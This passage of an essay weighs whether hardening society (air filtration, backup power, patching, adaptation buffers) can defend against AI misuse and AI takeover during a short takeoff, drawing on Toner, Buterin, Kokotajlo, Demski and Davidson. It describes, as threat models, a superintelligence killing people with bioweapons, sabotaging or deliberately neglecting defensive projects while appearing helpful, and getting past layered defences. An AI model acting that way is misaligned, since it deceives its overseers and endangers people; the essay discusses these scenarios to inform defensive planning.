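AI could learn to defeat a particular defence well before the end of the takeoff, the deadline used so far. The DEW Line was a chain of Arctic radar stations that the United States and Canada built in under three years to detect Soviet bombers. It entered full operation in August 1957, the same month the Soviet Union first successfully tested an intercontinental missile, which the radars could not detect.

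In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz separates several events that people often treat as one when discussing AI timelines. They include the arrival of an AI with certain abilities, its first large effect on the physical world, visible AI takeover, and a point of no return after which people can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return matters most for defence, and it could come before superintelligence. An AI that was better than people at hacking and persuasion, but not at everything else, might already be able to secure its position.

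If AI became able to defeat a defence halfway between AC and ASI, the takeoff would have to last twice as long for a project to reach first use in time. The share of urgent projects that did so would fall from 67% to about 50% with Lifland's odds, and from 50% to about 30% with the shorter odds. Starting a year late would reduce the share by about as much.

Defences that depend on physics should generally outlast those that depend on outwitting the attacker. Training staff to recognise fraudulent emails might fail early, because AI can already write convincing ones and will get better at it. A program that blocks known attacks fails when someone finds a new one. An air filter removes particles of a given size whoever designed the virus they carry, so a cleverer attacker would have to find a route that avoids the air. Keeping a machine off any network similarly blocks attacks over the network,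 though an attacker could still persuade someone to connect it.

### The case for hardening

Several writers have argued that society should prepare for dangerous AI abilities instead of relying only on keeping them out of the wrong hands. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner points out that the most capable models keep getting more expensive to train, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Something that once required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government that tried to permanently stop everyone from reaching a given level would have to monitor a growing number of people, with declining success.

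Toner calls the gap an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee that a dangerous ability is coming and ends when that ability is widely available. Defenders could use that time to help power and water companies change their security practices, build the best models' hacking skills into defensive software, stockpile protective equipment or screen orders for synthetic DNA. Toner offers these as examples of the kind of work needed, not as expert recommendations.

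An adaptation buffer is a defence window for misuse by people. Companies can lengthen it by delaying the open release of a dangerous ability, so that the window ends later. Better forecasts and tests also lengthen it, because they make it start earlier. For example, trials that measure how much a model helps people to make biological weapons can reveal a danger before anyone exploits it.

A buffer of a few months would be long enough to install patches and distribute existing stocks, and two years would be long enough to finish most urgent equipment projects. The buffer for one ability might last longer than a short takeoff. But if several new threats arrived together within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner does not "particularly like our chances". Toner is also much less confident that adaptation would work against attempts by AI itself to take control, which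 the argument leaves out.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give a wider framework that does include loss of control. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI ability while taking as given that the ability exists and how far it has spread. Society can act at three points:

| Type of measure | What it does | Example for attacks on infrastructure |
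|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | makes harmful use harder or less attractive | agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | makes harmful use less likely to succeed | AI that finds and patches flaws |
| Remedy | limits the damage once an attack succeeds | backup power for hospitals, drills for restarting the grid |

The framework is useful for planning for a short takeoff because a remedy may be available when a complete defence is not. Hospitals can install generators without knowing which flaw an attacker will use or waiting for every power company to patch its systems. The suggested remedies for loss of control include removing harmful AI decision-makers from important roles, which people would have to do early, while they still had the power to do it.

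Bernardi and colleagues also describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society assesses a risk, chooses a response, puts it in place and measures how well it worked. They use "resilience" to mean the capacity to carry out this cycle. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can implement solutions, and that some damage may be permanent.

If one round takes 13 months, the median for the Pentagon's finished projects, a one-year takeoff would end before the first round finished. A three-year takeoff would allow two full rounds, enough to correct one mistake. The military needed a second round in Iraq because its first choice, the armoured Humvee, was inadequate.

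Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes speeding up defensive technology in particular, an approach known as defensive acceleration or d/acc. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he says the aim is to develop technologies that make defence easier than attack without giving more power to a central authority, which he thinks could itself become a danger. Examples include clean indoor air, vaccines with openly published designs and tools for checking information online.

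Critics in AI safety told Buterin that his plan would be fine if there were fifty years to carry it out, but there might be only three years until general AI and another three until superintelligence. They wanted governments to slow dangerous AI as well. Buterin called this the most compelling objection and agreed that an answer had to include some way to slow AI down.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so the value of AI to a country will depend partly on how well the country limits the damage. On this view, hardening through better security and backup systems would recoup some of its cost even if no takeoff happened.

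### Could it work against a superintelligence?

*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) makes the most detailed case that hardening could matter even then. In the darker ending of the AI 2027 scenario, a superintelligence kills nearly everyone in 2030 by releasing a dozen biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest ought to be able to install sensors and air filters in buildings.

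In the argument's rough arithmetic, better air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, rapid detection of infections by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. Epidemiologists usually estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Dividing by 18 brings that down to one or less, so the outbreak would die out.

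The result depends heavily on coverage. If half of all transmission happens in buildings without the new equipment, better air cuts transmission to 0.5 + 0.5/4, or 62.5% of its former level, which is a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The combined factor falls to about 7, and a disease that would otherwise spread from one person to 15 still spreads to two, so the outbreak grows, although more slowly. Getting the equipment into most buildings before the attack is therefore as important as inventing it.

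Buterin expects software defenders to have the advantage in the long run. He argues that attackers will find many bugs while only they have an AI that is superb at finding them, but once developers have it too, they can remove the bugs before releasing a program. That may be true of new code for critical systems. But Project Glasswing found that discovering flaws is no longer the slow part, and people would still have to install the better code on existing machines.

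Buterin suggests that a defence might only have to make an attack likely to fail in part, because an AI that already held a powerful position could lose that position by attacking. He doesn't claim that people would win such a war cleanly. The plan has three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must control physical security, and they must not all answer to the leading AI. The leading AI must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. It must also not control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

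Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that a friendly superintelligence working with a rival company could defeat any particular attack, given careful preparation. But he worries that no such rival would exist, because power would probably be too concentrated by then. Even a six-month lead might be too much. The stronger AI could think of an attack that nobody had prepared for, or sabotage the preparations.

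Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argues in the same discussion that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any plan people can think of now, so showing that one plan would fail does little to show that the superintelligence would fail. He adds that the best AIs in the scenario are on the same side. If they were designing the world's defensive technology, they could fail to produce whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version.

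How much a six-month lead matters depends on whether AI progress is accelerating. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI improves at the same steady exponential rate, the ratio between the leader and a rival stays fixed. If progress is faster than exponential, the ratio grows. The example from the discussion of takeoff speeds shows how much it can grow. If the leading company's software doubles in efficiency every four months, it is always about 2.8 times as efficient as the software of a rival six months behind. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, the leader completes five doublings in 11 months. By then the rival has completed only about 1.4, so the leader's software is 12 times as efficient.

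Greater efficiency would not necessarily be enough to win a conflict, though. Tom Davidson replied to Kokotajlo that a six-month lag seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would each take years. If so, the long times in the table would limit the attacker as well. An AI that needed its own factories, robots and power stations would have to wait for parts like anyone else, unless it could persuade people to build them for other reasons. His argument is weaker for attacks that need only computers or a small laboratory.

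Davidson also thinks people might catch an AI that was holding back. A company could ask human experts and the AI for separate lists of the 50 most promising defences, and a good idea missing from the AI's list would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo expects an AI could avoid suspicion by running many impressive projects and neglecting only the few that mattered. Experts often disagree about priorities, so no single omission would prove bad intent. The company's response would therefore depend largely on whether its leaders already distrusted the AI.

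There is also a practical objection, which doesn't depend on superintelligence, that a defence can be possible in principle and affordable but still go unbuilt for years. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-encouraged delusions before the first cases appeared. He also pointed out that even after Covid, governments did not invest massively in defences against the next pandemic. The slow progress of the 100 Days Mission supports this second point.

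A measure that lowers the chance of human extinction is valuable even if the remaining chance is still too high. Hardening is therefore worth doing, but an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) gives a good reason not to treat it as a substitute for controlling AI. The essay calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI, arguing that other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level, and that other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

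Finding a way round a defence takes time and carries risk, which is the best reply to the claim that a superintelligence would always find one. Suppose an AI had to get past five separate defences and had a 90% chance of getting past each one. It would get past all five only 59% of the time, and an AI that expected to lose everything if it failed might prefer to wait. Meanwhile, people could install more defences or discover what it was planning.

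But the 59% is correct only if the five chances are independent. If all five defences run the same software, or if the same AI designed them, one flaw could let an attacker through all of them. A quickly improving AI might also gain more from the delay than the defenders would.

Hardening looks valuable against people who misuse AI, and against AI systems that are somewhat better than people at some kinds of attack. It could also help against a superintelligence if several trustworthy AIs were close behind it. There is little reason to expect it to hold against a single superintelligence that was far ahead, trusted by its makers and in charge of building the defences. Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both see some benefit in delay. Kokotajlo accepts that a later superintelligence would leave more room for defensive technology, and Buterin thinks superintelligence would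 be less dangerous in ten years than in three.

### Starting before the emergency

An early start helps some defences more than others. The table uses Lifland's odds to show how much a project would gain by starting one year before AC.

| Time needed | Starts when AC arrives | Starts a year earlier | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (patching most popular websites) | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| 12 months (staffing airport checkpoints) | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
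| 31 months (the atomic bomb plants) | 46% | 61% | 15 points |

A year's head start helps most with defences that take about a year. Work that takes two months can mostly wait, as long as the people who would do it are ready. New industrial capacity needs several years' head start, so the decision to build transformers, factories and chips with built-in controls has to come long before anyone can be sure they are needed.

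The fast times in the first table also depended on earlier preparation, as in Uganda. A government that wants to disconnect dangerous systems within hours must already have the legal authority, a list of who runs them and a way to check that they are disconnected. Preparations like these cost little compared with a factory, as do keeping trial protocols approved, signing supply contracts that officials can expand quickly, and paying the maintainers of important free software.

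Measures that would help against many kinds of attack are safer to begin with, because nobody knows which kind will come first. Examples include protective equipment, clean air, backup power and spare transformers. They would also be useful in an ordinary epidemic or storm, so the money would not be wasted if takeoff forecasts were wrong. People can install them now with tools they already trust, which avoids Demski's problem of defences designed by an untrustworthy AI. Someone would have to maintain them, because stocks expire and workers forget skills they don't use.

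Slowing AI development would allow more time for every defence. In July 2026, Kokotajlo and five co-authors proposed a plan to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo argued that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems that superintelligence creates. All 30 of the Pentagon's projects would have reached first use well within ten years. But the defences would still have to be built, and some of the checks needed to enforce a slowdown could themselves take years to develop. Hardening would also support a slowdown, because secure chips and computers make one easier to verify.

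If the forecasts are right, it may already be too late to start a defence a year before AC. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave median dates for AC of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that companies went as fast as they could. If AC arrives in November 2027, a project that needed to start a year earlier should have begun in November 2026. If it arrives in January 2030, a government could still complete a three-year project first, but only if it decided to do so almost at once.
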